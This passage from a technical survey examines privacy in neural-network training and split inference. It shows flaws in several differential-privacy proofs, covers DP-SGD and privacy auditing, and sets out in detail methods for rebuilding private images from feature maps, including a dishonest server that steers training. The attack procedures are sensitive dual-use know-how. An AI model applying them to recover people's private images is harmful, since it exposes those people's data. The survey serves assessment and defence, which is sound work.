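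Let S be the set of updates that are not multiples of h(x₁). Then Pr[D′ gives S] = q and Pr[D gives S] = 0, and the definition requires

q ≤ e^ε · 0 + δ.

So δ must be at least q, however large ε is. In the CIFAR-10 run, q is 0.005, but Rao and colleagues state a δ of 0.00001, which is 500 times smaller.

The algorithm draws its starting weights at random, and the proof allows the observer to know them, because it adds up the privacy loss of each step given the weights from the step before. But the theorem fails even if the starting weights stay secret. They all lie between −1/√k and 1/√k, where k is the number of inputs to each unit. In a network with a single layer, h is just the image. Without x₂, the weights attached to the middle feature never leave that interval. With x₂ in the batch, one of them moves by an amount proportional to the learning rate, and a high enough learning rate almost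 always pushes it out. The theorem sets no limit on the learning rate, so its guarantee can't hold in general for any δ below q.

The problem can remain even if the labels are public and the guarantee only needs to hide what x₂ looks like, not whether it was in the dataset. Suppose the second dataset replaces x₂ with a different image x₂′ that has the same label. If h(x₂) is not a combination of h(x₁) and h(x₂′), the second dataset still cannot produce an update made from x₂ alone or from x₁ and x₂ together, and x₂ still enters the batch with probability q.

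The counterexample refutes the theorem and its step-by-step proof, but it doesn't provide an attack on weights released after 20,000 steps. By then each of the 50,000 images has contributed about a hundred times, and someone who sees only the final weights can't simply divide one update by another. The paper's experiments measure accuracy and training time, not leakage, so we don't know how much those weights reveal. Until someone finds a valid proof, buyers should treat such a model as having no differential privacy guarantee.

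An observer who sees the weights after every step can detect a training image much more easily. In the two-image example with a single-layer network, the chance that x₂ misses all 20,000 batches is 0.995^20,000, or less than 10⁻⁴³, so such an observer is practically certain to detect it.

The networks in the paper also use batch normalisation, which rescales each image's features using averages over the whole batch. Changing one image therefore changes the softmax outputs of the others, but the analysis assumes that only the changed image's output is affected. Batch normalisation also stores running averages of the features in the trained model, and the algorithm adds no noise to them.

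### Noise at an inner layer

Some methods add the noise earlier in the network. *DP-FP* (Du and Mi, 2021) fine-tunes language models to classify sentences. It limits the norm of the feature vector just before the last layer, adds Gaussian noise to that vector, and then uses an ordinary optimiser. For BERT, this means adding noise to 768 numbers instead of 110 million weights. On a larger model, average accuracy over four tasks was 91.34% at ε below 3, less than one percentage point below training without privacy. Du and Mi justify the guarantee with the same post-processing argument.

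The argument is sound for the part of the network after the noise. The last layer receives only the noisy list h̃, so its gradient, e h̃ᵀ, depends only on h̃, the public label and the current weights. But the gradient of any earlier layer still contains that layer's clean input, so if training updates those layers too, the noise does not protect their weights.

Over many steps, the last layer also loses its protection. Training on an image x₂ changes the early layers with no noise added, and the changed layers then produce different features for every other image. The noise is only large enough to hide a change in one image's features. The last layer's guarantee therefore holds only if the early layers stay fixed or are also trained privately. A developer who freezes an encoder trained on public data and trains only the layers after the noise can use the post-processing argument for the whole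 model.

*Differentially-Private Neural Network Training with Private Features and Public Labels* (Monir and Ghinita, 2024) also protects the images and leaves the labels public. The extended version, *An Adaptive Technique for Neural Network Training with Private Features and Public Labels* (Monir, Fauzan and colleagues, 2026), caps each number in the second-to-last layer's output and adds Gaussian noise to it. Because the noise grows with the width of that layer, Monir, Fauzan and colleagues place a funnel of steadily narrower layers before it. Their algorithm adds no noise to the gradients of the funnel or of anything before it, so training those layers on private images leaves the same gap as in DP-FP. Rao and colleagues describe the 2024 method as also clipping each record's gradient, but even if it does, clipping without noise wouldn't close the gap.

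*DP-Forward* (2023) describes an arrangement that fits the post-processing rule better. Users of a language-model service download the part of the model that produces noisy embeddings, run it on their own text and share only the embeddings. Whatever the service computes from those embeddings alone is post-processing. The noise can protect text submitted to the trained model as well as training text.

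### How DP-SGD handles the activations

DP-SGD adds noise after the activations have entered the gradient. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) describes a version in which each record enters the batch with probability q. The algorithm computes each record's gradient over all the weights as one list g. If the length of g (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) exceeds a limit C, the algorithm scales g down to length C. It then sums the lists, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every entry, and divides by the expected batch size. One record can change the sum by at most C, however large its activations are, because g already includes their effect when the algorithm scales it.

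Clipping alone would not hide h. With h = (2, 0, 5) and an error of 1.1, one class's part of the gradient is (2.2, 0, 5.5) for the weights and 1.1 for the bias, which together form a vector with a norm of about 6. Clipping that vector to C = 1 gives roughly (0.37, 0, 0.91) and 0.18, and dividing the weight entries by the bias entry still gives (2, 0, 5). The noise hides h. At σ = 4, a value that Abadi and colleagues use in an example, the noise added to each entry has a standard deviation more than four times the largest clipped entry.

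Such heavy noise is practical because it averages out over many records and steps, while the privacy loss grows slowly. With q = 0.01, σ = 4 and 10,000 steps, the accounting method of Abadi and colleagues gives ε ≈ 1.26 at δ = 10⁻⁵, where the best earlier method gave about 9.34. The guarantee holds against someone who has the weights, knows the training procedure and controls all the other training records.

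Stevens, Ngong and colleagues (2022), in *Backpropagation Clipping for Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, bound the two factors of the gradient separately. They clip each layer's input to length C₁ and the error signal coming back to it to length C₂. The layer's weight gradient for one record then has length at most C₁C₂, and they add noise in proportion to that bound. Clipping the input explicitly limits the activation, which the Dirichlet method does not do.

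| Method | Where the noise enters | Weights it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues | Softmax output | None |
| Du and Mi; Monir and colleagues | Features before the last layer | The last layer, if the earlier layers are frozen |
| DP-SGD | Each batch's summed gradient, after clipping each record's | All |
| Backpropagation clipping | Each layer's gradient, after clipping its input and error signal | All, if the noise is the right size |

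The qualification in the last row matters because the published code for backpropagation clipping added too little noise. In *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022), Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues trained 100,000 networks on a standard set of handwritten digits and 100,000 more on the same set plus one mislabelled digit. They guessed "present" when a network's loss on the extra digit was below a threshold. They did so for 4.922% of the networks trained with the digit and 0.174% of those trained without it. After allowing for chance, the ratio implies ε > 2.79, but the claimed value was 0.21. The code divided by the batch size one time too many, which made the noise too small by a factor of 4,096. Stevens and colleagues accepted the finding and began increasing the noise, which lowers accuracy considerably.

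Similar mistakes have appeared in other versions of DP-SGD. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) audited a version that clips the batch's average gradient instead of each record's gradient. Its claimed ε was 1.27, but the audit showed that the true value was above 35. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) detected an error in another version, which divides each gradient by the batch size before clipping it.

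A sensible next step would be to audit the Dirichlet method, which need not take much computation. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that 1,000 networks, about eight hours on one graphics processor, would have been enough to reject the ε of 0.21 claimed for backpropagation clipping. That method had outperformed the previous state of the art by a factor of 30, and such an unusually large gain is a good reason to run an audit before trusting the privacy claim.

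### What DP-SGD covers

DP-SGD, when implemented correctly, protects the training records at every layer, because the weights are differentially private and any feature maps that outsiders compute from them are post-processing. Variants that distribute the noise unevenly across layers keep this property if they account for the privacy loss correctly.

The guarantee has limits even for training records. It applies to one record, so someone with ten photographs in the training set gets weaker protection than someone with one. It also covers only what people compute from the weights without using the private data again. If a hospital runs its training scans through the finished network and saves the feature maps, the guarantee does not cover those maps. Nor does it cover split learning, where the device sends the server a feature map of each training image, because adding noise to the gradients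 does not change the feature maps sent.

An inference input has no protection at all from DP-SGD, because the noise went into the weights before the image arrived.

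## Rebuilding the image when the network is known

An attacker who has a feature map and knows the layers that produced it can search for the image. The attacker guesses an image, runs it through those layers, compares the result with the observed feature map, and changes the guess to bring the two closer. This requires the weights of those layers, but no training images or queries to the victim's device.

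### Searching for an image with the same feature map

The attack of He and colleagues looks for the image x that minimises

‖f₁(x) − v‖² + λ · TV(x),

where v is the observed feature map and f₁ stands for the layers on the device. The first term subtracts one feature map from the other, squares every difference and adds up the squares. The true image brings this term to zero, apart from rounding. Other images may do so too, and some of them look like television static.

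The second term helps to choose among them. TV is the total variation, a sum over all pixels of the difference between each pixel and its neighbours:

TV(x) = Σ ((xᵢ₊₁,ⱼ − xᵢ,ⱼ)² + (xᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ − xᵢ,ⱼ)²)^(β/2).

An area of even colour adds nothing to the sum, while random noise adds a lot. The weight λ sets how much smoothness matters relative to a close match. The smoothness term is the simplest form of image prior, since it assumes only that neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be alike.

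The search goes as follows:

1. Start from a uniform grey image, with every intensity at half its maximum.
2. Run the image through f₁ and compute the objective.
3. Use backpropagation to find how the objective would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. The calculation is the one that trains a network, except that the weights stay fixed and the pixels change.
4. Move every pixel a small step in the direction that lowers the objective, and return to step 2.

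He and colleagues used Adam, a common optimiser that adapts the step size for each pixel. For shallow layers they took 500 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, and for deep layers 5,000 steps at 0.001. They advise a larger λ for deeper layers, because a deep feature map contains less information about the image and the attacker must rely more on the prior.

### Inversion as a way to understand networks

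The method began as a research tool. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014) used it in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* to see which parts of a photograph a network keeps. Researchers had inverted small networks by gradient descent since the 1980s, but without any penalty for unnatural images. Mahendran and Vedaldi added two penalties, total variation and the sum of the sixth powers of the pixel values. The second stays small for ordinary intensities and grows very fast for extreme ones, which keeps the image within a normal range.

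The exponent β in the total variation affects how sharp the edges in the rebuilt image are. When a row of pixels has to rise from 0 to 100, a single jump and ten steps of 10 both add 100 to the penalty if β = 1, so a sharp edge is penalized no more than a gradual slope. If β = 2, the jump adds 10,000 and the ten steps add 1,000 in total, so the penalty is lower for the slope. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that β = 1 left isolated spikes in images rebuilt from layers after a pooling step. Setting β = 2 removed the spikes but blurred the edges. He et al. used β = 1 and were satisfied with the results.

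Mahendran and Vedaldi tried to reconstruct 100 photographs from the output of each of the 20 stages of a close copy of AlexNet, a classifier from 2012. The network had not trained on these photographs. The reconstructions from the first few stages were almost exact, and those from all the convolutional layers were faithful but fuzzier in the deeper layers. The fully connected layers gave parts of the right object in the wrong arrangement. For example, a photograph of a flamingo came back as several flamingos of different sizes. Mahendran and Vedaldi also produced five different pictures from the 1,000 numbers just before the softmax, and the network computed nearly the same numbers for all five.

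The error is the distance between the feature maps of the rebuilt image and those of the original, as a percentage of the typical distance between the feature maps of two different photographs. It was about 10% at the first convolution and lowest at the last layer, at 8.5%, even though the images rebuilt from the last layer looked least like the originals. A small error therefore shows that the search found matching feature maps, but the image can still be wrong. With a much weaker smoothness penalty, the feature maps still matched closely, but the images barely resembled natural photographs.

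### The 2019 attack on split inference

He and colleagues applied this tool to split inference. They trained the network with six convolutional layers on CIFAR-10, cut it at three depths, and ran the search on images at each cut. The pixel errors below are calculated from their PSNR figures using the formula in the first section.

| Split point | PSNR (dB) | Typical pixel error, out of 255 | SSIM |
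|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution, before ReLU | 37.59 | 3.4 | 0.996 |
| Fourth convolution, after ReLU | 19.47 | 27 | 0.694 |
| Sixth convolution, after ReLU | 13.38 | 55 | 0.163 |

Most people cannot see an error of 3.4 grey levels. The rebuilt images were still good after the fourth convolution, but after the sixth they were hardly recognisable and scored well below the threshold of 0.3.

The first result is expected because the output of that convolution is a large set of linear equations in the pixels. The last is harder to interpret. If the fifth and sixth convolutions have 128 filters each, as in the example network, the feature map after the sixth still has 8,192 numbers, while the image has 3,072. Either those numbers no longer determine the image, or they do and the search did not find it. A decoder network that He and colleagues trained on pairs of images and feature maps reached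 an SSIM of 0.312 at the same split point, which is some evidence that the last result was partly due to the search.

### When a layer can be undone

A convolution is a linear map, and with enough independent outputs it loses no information about its input. ReLU can lose information because it replaces negative values with zero. A positive output after ReLU still gives the attacker an exact linear equation in the inputs, but a zero shows only that the weighted sum was not positive.

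An image with two pixels, (x₁, x₂) = (3, 1), passes through three filters that compute x₁ − x₂, x₂ − x₁ and x₁ + x₂. Their outputs are 2, −2 and 4, which ReLU turns into 2, 0 and 4. The two positive outputs give x₁ − x₂ = 2 and x₁ + x₂ = 4, so the image must be (3, 1). If the third filter computes −x₁ − x₂ instead, the outputs after ReLU are 2, 0 and 0, which the images (3, 1), (4, 2) and (100, 98) all produce.

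Behrmann, Dittmer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Analysis of Invariance and Robustness via Invertibility of ReLU-Networks* that the output of a ReLU layer uniquely determines its input when the filters with positive outputs include as many linearly independent ones as there are inputs. In practice the input is rarely unique otherwise, because the inequalities from the zero outputs would have to narrow the possible inputs to a single point. They tested a layer of 3,500 units on 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, and treated any image with at least 784 positive outputs as uniquely determined. With fewer than about 723 positive outputs, the set of inputs that fitted was always unbounded. Between those counts, whether it was unbounded depended on the image.

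A narrow layer can lose much of the information in an image. In a network whose first layer had only 100 units, Behrmann and colleagues altered an image of a 3 until it looked like a 6, and then like a 4, without changing any of the 100 outputs. Those outputs give at most 100 equations for 784 pixels, so the attacker can change the image in at least 684 independent directions without changing the outputs.

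*Globally Injective ReLU Networks* (Puthawala, Kothari and colleagues, 2020) proved that a ReLU layer needs at least twice as many outputs as inputs to lose no information about any input. This is easiest to see in a layer that adds no constants, where a filter that gives a positive number for x gives a negative one for −x, which ReLU sets to zero. So x and −x need separate sets of filters, each with at least as many filters as there are inputs. If the weights are random Gaussian, the layer needs somewhere between 3.4 and 10.5 times as many outputs as inputs. *Inverting Deep Generative models, One layer at a time* (2019) shows that, with random weights and enough outputs, an attacker can work back through a deep network one layer at a time by solving linear systems.

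The factor of two concerns every possible input, but an attacker only has to recover one photograph, so the factor is not a privacy test. A layer that copies each pixel and applies ReLU has a factor of one, yet it loses nothing on images because pixel intensities are never negative. *Injectivity of ReLU-layers* (2024) describes practical ways to check whether a layer is injective on inputs within a bounded range, which suits pixels better.

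The second convolution of the CIFAR-10 network has 65,536 inputs and 65,536 outputs, so it fails the test. But its inputs all come from images of 3,072 numbers, and a network can be one-to-one on its images even if one of its layers is not one-to-one on every possible input. Near any given image, a network of convolutions and ReLUs behaves like a single matrix, and that matrix can determine the image by itself only if at least 3,072 numbers in the feature map are positive. In the example network, that is 9% of the feature map after the fourth convolution and 37.5% after the sixth, where the requirement is harder to meet.

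Even a layer that loses nothing in principle can be hard to undo. Leaky ReLU multiplies negative numbers by a small slope instead of setting them to zero. With a slope of 0.01, inverting the layer multiplies any rounding error or noise in those values by 100. Behrmann and colleagues describe a similar effect with ordinary ReLU. If it zeroes the output of the one filter that responded strongly to some pattern, the remaining filters may still determine that pattern, but so weakly that a large change in the image makes only a tiny change in the feature map.

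A strided convolution loses information much as pooling does, by making the array smaller. With a stride of two, the filters move two pixels at a time and produce a quarter as many outputs per channel as they would with a stride of one. Adding channels makes up for some of this loss, so the grid size alone is a poor measure of what an attacker can recover.

Among ordinary layers, fully connected ones make the image hardest to rebuild, because they lose its layout and usually have far fewer outputs than inputs. He et al. recommend keeping at least one of them on the device. The advice is sound, but fully connected layers come last in these networks, so the device would have to run every convolution first, which defeats most of the purpose of splitting the network.

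A network can classify images accurately without discarding the information needed to rebuild them. Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018), in *i-RevNet*, built a network that classifies ImageNet photographs successfully. Anyone with its weights can run it backwards exactly from any point before the final step that produces the classes. Ordinary networks come fairly close to this in their early layers. Gilbert, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Understanding the Invertibility of Convolutional Neural Networks*, explain why with a model that assumes random weights and sparse signals, and they found several trained networks consistent with it.

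### Undoing the network block by block

Searching through forty layers at once is difficult, so later attacks undo a few layers at a time. Dong, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Privacy Vulnerability of Split Computing to Data-Free Model Inversion Attacks*, train a small network to reverse each block of the device's layers, beginning with the block nearest the image.

Training these inverters requires images, and the attacker is assumed to have none. Dong and colleagues get around this by using the mean and variance of each channel over the training data, which batch normalisation stores in the trained model. The attacker adjusts random images until their feature maps have the same means and variances, with a smoothness penalty to keep the images natural. Ten thousand of these synthetic images were enough to attack networks trained on 1.28 million real ones.

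For each block, the training reduces three errors together:

- the difference between the block's true input and the inverter's estimate of it;
- the difference between the original image and the image that the whole chain of inverters returns;
- the difference between the feature maps of those two images when the attacker runs both through the original network.

The image error is there because a small mistake in one inverter grows as it passes through the others.

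Dong and colleagues recovered recognisable photographs of 224 × 224 pixels from feature maps taken after 21 of the 22 convolutional blocks of RepVGG-A0, and after 42 convolutional layers of ResNet-50. On RepVGG, the average PSNR was 18.83 decibels, a typical error of 29 grey levels. The search method of He and colleagues got 10.90 decibels on the same task, or 73 grey levels. It took about 210 seconds for four images, while Dong and colleagues' trained inverters took 0.015 seconds, not counting training time.

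These experiments also measured what stride and depth cost. Quality fell noticeably at the second convolution of RepVGG, where a stride of two cuts 602,112 numbers to 150,528, exactly as many as the image has. Yet after the fifth block, beyond three such reductions, recovery was nearly perfect, and the small knobs on a photographed oscilloscope were still clear. Between the eighth and sixteenth blocks quality hardly changed, so a designer who moved the split point from one to the other would add work to the device and gain almost no privacy. Only the last two layers made a large difference. After the final fully connected layer, the attack recovered little more than the main colour. (With a decoder that they trained on real images, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, got colours and rough contours even from the class probabilities.)

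Reconstruction quality also depends on how the network was trained. A ResNet-50 trained without labels gave better reconstructions than one trained in the usual way. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2024) conclude in their survey *Model Inversion Attacks* that the depth of the split does not reliably guarantee protection, because protection depends on the architecture and the task.

### PEEL and residual networks

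Residual networks, or ResNets, are among the most widely used image classifiers. Each of their blocks has a skip connection that adds the block's input to its output. Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *PEEL the Layers and Find Yourself*, exploit this. They write a block with input x and output y as

y = Wₛx + W₂ · ReLU(W₁x),

where the three W's are convolutions whose weights the attacker knows. However much ReLU removes, y still contains Wₛx.

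The attack splits W₁x into its positive part p and its negative part n, so that W₁x = p − n. If W₁x is (3, −2), then p is (3, 0) and n is (0, 2). The block's output is then Wₛx + W₂p, which is linear in the unknowns x and p. The remaining difficulty is that p and n must never both be nonzero at the same position. PEEL minimises ‖y − Wₛx − W₂p‖² over x, p and n, with heavy penalties for breaking this condition or W₁x = p − n. It resets any negative entry of p or n to zero after every step and takes 2,000 steps per block.

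PEEL works in the opposite direction from the method of Dong and colleagues. It starts with the deepest block, treats the recovered x as the output of the preceding block, and continues to the front of the network. The opening convolution and pooling have no skip connection, so PEEL uses the search of Mahendran and Vedaldi for those layers. The printed penalty has a sign error, with W₁x − p − n where the constraint requires W₁x − p + n.

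Arif and colleagues tested it on a 152-layer face recognition network, with two classes of 30 celebrity photographs each. The figures are PSNR in decibels.

| Attack and target network | Class 1 | Class 2 |
|---|---|---|
| PEEL, random weights, no pooling | 20.12 | 23.24 |
| PEEL, random weights, pooling | 15.76 | 18.55 |
| PEEL, pretrained weights, no pooling | 12.59 | 14.29 |
| PEEL, pretrained weights, pooling | 10.71 | 12.21 |
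| Generative attack | 8.28 | 8.18 |
| Search of Mahendran and Vedaldi | 5.53 | 7.90 |

The paper reports a mean squared error an order of magnitude lower than that of the generative attack, but this holds for a network with random weights and no pooling, which nobody would deploy. With pretrained weights and pooling, the error for class 1 is 5,770, compared with 10,493 for the generative attack. This is lower by a factor of 1.8, and a typical pixel is still off by 76 grey levels. The generative attack is also an odd baseline, because it is designed to produce a typical face from the training data, not the particular photograph.

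The comparison with direct search is even less informative. The search's mean squared error for class 1 was 18,220, which is worse than a plain mid-grey picture could score, since that picture's error is at most 128² = 16,384. The search was probably badly tuned for this network, and a properly tuned one might have done better.

PEEL's errors also build up as it works backward through the network. In a test with ten faces on a ResNet-18 without pooling, PSNR was 26.0 at the deepest group of blocks and 16.5 at the first. PEEL failed on VGG and AlexNet, which have no skip connections. The lack of skip connections isn't reliable protection, though, because Dong and colleagues inverted a version of RepVGG that has none either.

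### Recognising a failed attack

A poor reconstruction can mean that the feature map hides the image or that the attack went wrong, and someone assessing a system has to know which. If the attack went wrong, the penalty weight λ is the likely cause. When λ is too small, the rebuilt image has spikes and high-frequency noise, and when it is too large, the image has blurred edges and washed-out colour. Mahendran and Vedaldi tried three weights, each ten times the last. At the first convolution, raising λ a hundredfold increased the feature error from 10% to 41%. At the last layer, the weakest penalty gave the lowest feature error, but a stronger one gave images that made more sense, so they chose the weights partly by eye.

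The search can also get stuck in one of the objective's many local minima, where every small change to the image raises the score although a much better image exists elsewhere. An assessor, unlike an attacker, has the true image and can test for this. The true image has a feature distance of zero, so its score is λ times its total variation. If the rebuilt image scores higher, the search stopped too early, and more steps, a different step size or a new starting image may help. If it scores lower, the problem is the objective, which ranks a wrong image above the true one, and the attacker needs a smaller λ or a better prior. Perera and colleagues, for example, use a generative model to fill in what the features don't determine.

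A reconstructed image can have the right shapes but the wrong colour and brightness. PEEL's images came out too dark with pretrained weights. Arif and colleagues suspect this happened because their penalty favours small values and trained weights make the problem numerically unstable. A face that is much too dark has a low PSNR, but people may still recognise it.

A failed search is weak evidence that a feature map is safe, even if the assessor tuned the search carefully. In *A Privacy Study of Sparse Collaborative Inference*, Hoefler, Mueller and Samek (2026) cut a ResNet-18 partway through and attacked the same feature maps with a total-variation search and with a trained decoder. On small natural photographs, the search reached an SSIM of 0.436 and the decoder 0.559. On faces, the search reached 0.516 and the decoder 0.840.

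The gap between the search and the decoder was widest when the device sent only the positions of the largest 5% of the values, without the values themselves. On faces, the search scored 0.076 and the decoder 0.751, so an assessor who had run only the search would have passed a system that leaks recognisable faces. The search scored higher (0.161) after the researchers had shuffled blocks of those positions, which suggests that its objective suited this kind of data badly.

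## Rebuilding the image when the network is hidden

An attacker who lacks the weights of the device's layers can still learn to undo those layers from examples, though they cannot search for a matching image as in the previous section. The attacker sends images through the layers, records the feature map that each image produces, and trains a second network, the decoder, to turn feature maps back into images. The trained decoder then rebuilds a victim's image from its feature map in a single pass.

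### The trained decoder

In 2015, Dosovitskiy and Brox trained a decoder to rebuild images from AlexNet's feature maps. The decoder works roughly like a classifier in reverse. Each of its up-convolutional layers doubles the height and width of the array by placing every value in the corner of a 2 × 2 block whose other entries are zero, and a convolution then fills the gaps. Training adjusts the decoder g to minimise the squared pixel error ‖x − g(v)‖² over many pairs of an image x and its feature map v.

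The decoder needs a lot of computation only during training. Once trained, it took about 5 milliseconds per image, compared with 6 seconds for Mahendran and Vedaldi's search. It also needs no gradients from the network under attack, because it can be trained on recorded feature maps and the images that produced them.

The squared error makes the rebuilt images blurry. Suppose two equally common images produce the same feature map, and one pixel is black (0) in the first and white (255) in the second. A decoder that picks one of the two values at random is off by 255 half the time, which gives a mean squared error of about 32,500. A decoder that always outputs 127.5 has half that error, so training pushes it towards a grey that neither image has at that pixel. In general, the best decoder by this measure returns the average of all the natural images that could have produced the feature map.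 Dosovitskiy and Brox therefore use the sharp parts of the output to see what the features determine, and the blurred parts to see what they leave open.

The decoder also learns what natural images usually look like, and details it fills in from this knowledge can be mistaken for recovered content. Dosovitskiy and Brox inverted HOG features, an older hand-designed description of the edges in an image, computed from greyscale pictures. Their decoder still coloured sky, sea and grass, quite often correctly, though it left some people grey and occasionally chose a wrong colour. The features contained no colour, so the decoder must have inferred all of it from the shapes and its training images.

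### Decoders against split inference

He and colleagues trained decoders for the CIFAR-10 network with six convolutional layers, using three kinds of query image. The figures are SSIM scores, and the last row repeats the white-box search results for comparison.

| Images the attacker sends | First convolution | Fourth convolution | Sixth convolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original training images | 0.999 | 0.694 | 0.312 |
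| Other images of the same kind | 0.999 | 0.680 | 0.220 |
| Random noise | 1.000 | 0.293 | 0.044 |
| None (white-box search) | 0.996 | 0.694 | 0.163 |

Keeping the weights secret therefore gave no protection against an attacker who could send suitable queries. The decoder equalled or beat the search at every split point, probably because it had learned what CIFAR-10 pictures look like, while the search had only its smoothness penalty. The score of 0.312 at the sixth convolution is barely above the recognisability threshold of 0.3, and reaching it required the original training images. With other images of the same kind, the score fell below the threshold.

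Random noise works as training data for a decoder at the first convolution because that layer is a linear map, and sufficiently varied inputs determine a linear map completely. Deeper in the network, the units that ReLU sets to zero depend on the image. Noise and photographs presumably activate different units there, so a photograph's feature maps differ from those a decoder trained on noise has learned to invert.

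The attacker could instead train a copy of the device's layers on the recorded pairs, then run the white-box search on the copy. He et al. tried this with the original training images and got 0.977, 0.689 and 0.115 at the three split points, worse than the decoder each time.

Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Ginver*, remove the need for images altogether. Their attacker has only feature maps from earlier users and permission to query the device's layers. The decoder turns a feature map v into an image x̂, the attacker sends x̂ through the device's layers, and training reduces the distance D between the resulting feature map and v, with a smoothness penalty. To adjust the decoder, the attacker must know how D changes with each pixel, which normally requires the weights. Yin and colleagues estimate it from queries. They add n small random patterns δᵢ to x̂, query each altered image, and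 compute

∂D/∂x̂ ≈ (1/(nσ)) · Σ δᵢ · D(x̂ + σδᵢ),

where σ sets the size of the patterns. Patterns that increase the distance get more weight, so the sum points in the direction that makes the match worse, and training moves the opposite way.

This takes n queries for every image at every training step, so a strict query limit would hamper the attack. The attacker also needs many feature maps from the right kind of image. For CIFAR-10, Yin and colleagues set aside 12% of the dataset, 7,200 images, to train the decoder. A server in split inference receives such feature maps during normal operation.

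### An attacker who cannot query

For the query-free attacker, He and colleagues build a stand-in for the device's layers from the server's layers f₂ and a set of labelled images:

1. Put a new, untrained network in front of f₂.
2. Train the new network, with f₂ frozen, until the two together classify the labelled images correctly.
3. Treat the new network as if it were the device's layers, and run the white-box search on it with the victim's feature map.

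The results were much weaker than with queries. These are again SSIM scores on CIFAR-10.

| What the attacker has | First convolution | Fourth convolution | Sixth convolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training images and architecture | 0.910 | 0.175 | 0.042 |
| Similar images and architecture | 0.915 | 0.172 | 0.010 |
| Training images only | 0.634 | 0.271 | 0.025 |
| Similar images only | 0.155 | 0.047 | 0.079 |

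The attacker recovered recognisable images only from the first convolution, and even there needed the architecture or the training images. This is probably because correct classification constrains only the parts of the feature map that f₂ uses. Suppose f₂ uses the sum of two channels and ignores their difference. For an image where the device computes (3, 1), the stand-in may compute (0, 4), which f₂ treats the same way. When the attacker searches for an image whose stand-in features are (3, 1), the search finds a different image.

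He et al. conclude that owners should restrict queries and train on data whose distribution attackers don't know. This advice is reasonable against an attacker who sees only the finished network, but a server that takes part in training can do far more.

### Servers that steer the training

A dishonest server in split learning can send back gradients that train the device's layers to produce features that are easier to invert. Dosovitskiy and Brox had already found that when they trained AlexNet's weights together with the decoder's, they could reconstruct images almost perfectly from the last convolutional layer.

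Pasquini, Ateniese and Bernaschi (2020), in *Unleashing the Tiger*, turned this into an attack. The server doesn't know the device's architecture, its weights or the task the clients want to learn. It needs only unlabelled public images of the same general kind, such as faces if the clients hold faces. It discards the agreed task and trains three networks of its own:

- The pilot is a small, simple network that turns public images into feature maps of the same size as the device's.
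- The inverse turns the pilot's feature maps back into images.
- The discriminator tries to tell the pilot's feature maps from the device's.

In each round, the device sends the feature maps of a batch of private images. The server trains the pilot and the inverse together to reproduce public images, and trains the discriminator to distinguish the device's feature maps from the pilot's. It then returns corrections that push the device's layers to produce feature maps that the discriminator classifies as the pilot's. After enough rounds, the two sets of feature maps overlap, and the server can apply the inverse to the feature maps the device sends.

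About 1,000 rounds were enough to rebuild handwritten digits, and about 3,000 to rebuild celebrity faces. Pasquini and colleagues tried four split depths and found that depth changed how long the attack took but made almost no difference to the final quality. In attacks on finished networks, by contrast, greater depth usually helps protect the victim. The choice of public images also mattered little. A server that used the celebrity faces as its public set could also rebuild pictures of infants and greyscale photographs from another collection, although the celebrity set had neither. When one digit was missing from the public images, its reconstruction error was usually only slightly higher than that of the other digits.

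A practical weakness of the attack is that the device's layers never learn the clients' task. The clients may not notice straight away, because they usually rely on the server to report the model's error, and the server can report false values. But *LightSplit* (2026) cites methods that detect this kind of tampering, and it treats passive reconstruction, in which the server follows the protocol and only analyses what it receives, as the main practical threat.

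Some passive attacks build a stand-in for the device's layers during training. *LightSplit* describes one, UnSplit, that needs only the architecture and no images, and alternates between improving its copy and improving its guess at the input. *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (2025) describes servers that train a "pseudo-client" without knowing even the structure of the real one. The most successful passive method, SDAR, comes from *Passive Inference Attacks on Split Learning via Adversarial Regularization* (2023). Like the stand-in of He and colleagues, it trains on the attacker's own images behind frozen server layers, but it adds adversarial training similar to the discriminator's. According to *LightSplit*, SDAR matches the image quality of the hijacking attack. Its results get worse, however, as the split moves deeper.

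### From averaging to generating

When many images fit the same features, a decoder that returns their average gives a blurry picture. *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (2016) attributed the over-smoothed results of Dosovitskiy and Brox to this averaging. Later attacks instead use a generative model, a network trained on many images to produce new ones like them. Given a feature map, it can produce one sharp picture that fits. *Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference* (2025) attacks a network trained on one collection of faces with StyleGAN2, a face generator trained on another.

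The newest attacks build on Stable Diffusion 2.1, a public model that generates images of almost anything from text. It works on latents, which are smaller arrays that represent images. An encoder compresses an image into a latent, and a decoder turns a latent back into an image. The attacks use flow matching to move a starting latent to a realistic one. Flow matching trains a network to predict a velocity, which is the direction and distance to move the latent.

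Ren, He and colleagues (2025), in *What Your Features Reveal*, need only queries, and their attack has an alignment stage and a flow-matching stage:

1. Send 4,096 photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, through the device's layers and record the feature maps.
2. Train an alignment network that spreads the many channels of a feature map over a larger grid and converts the result into a latent z_s. The training reduces the distance between z_s and the photograph's true latent z_x, and the pixel difference between the decoded z_s and the photograph.
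3. Freeze the alignment network and train the velocity network v on points along the straight line from z_s to z_x, where the correct velocity is z_x − z_s. Extra penalties compare the final image with the photograph.
4. For a victim's feature map, compute z_s, take a single step to z_s + v(z_s, 0), and decode.

One step is enough because the alignment stage already puts z_s close to its target. The table gives the results on 1,000 photographs for ResNet-50, which has 16 blocks. "Classified correctly" means a ResNet-50 gave the rebuilt image the original's label. For "same main object", a vision-language model described both images and compared the descriptions.

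| Split after block | PSNR (dB) | Typical pixel error, out of 255 | Classified correctly | Same main object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30.01 | 8 | 71.3% | 70.1% |
| 6 | 29.65 | 8 | 71.0% | 69.8% |
| 10 | 26.29 | 12 | 69.8% | 63.4% |
| 16 | 20.31 | 25 | 36.8% | 18.0% |

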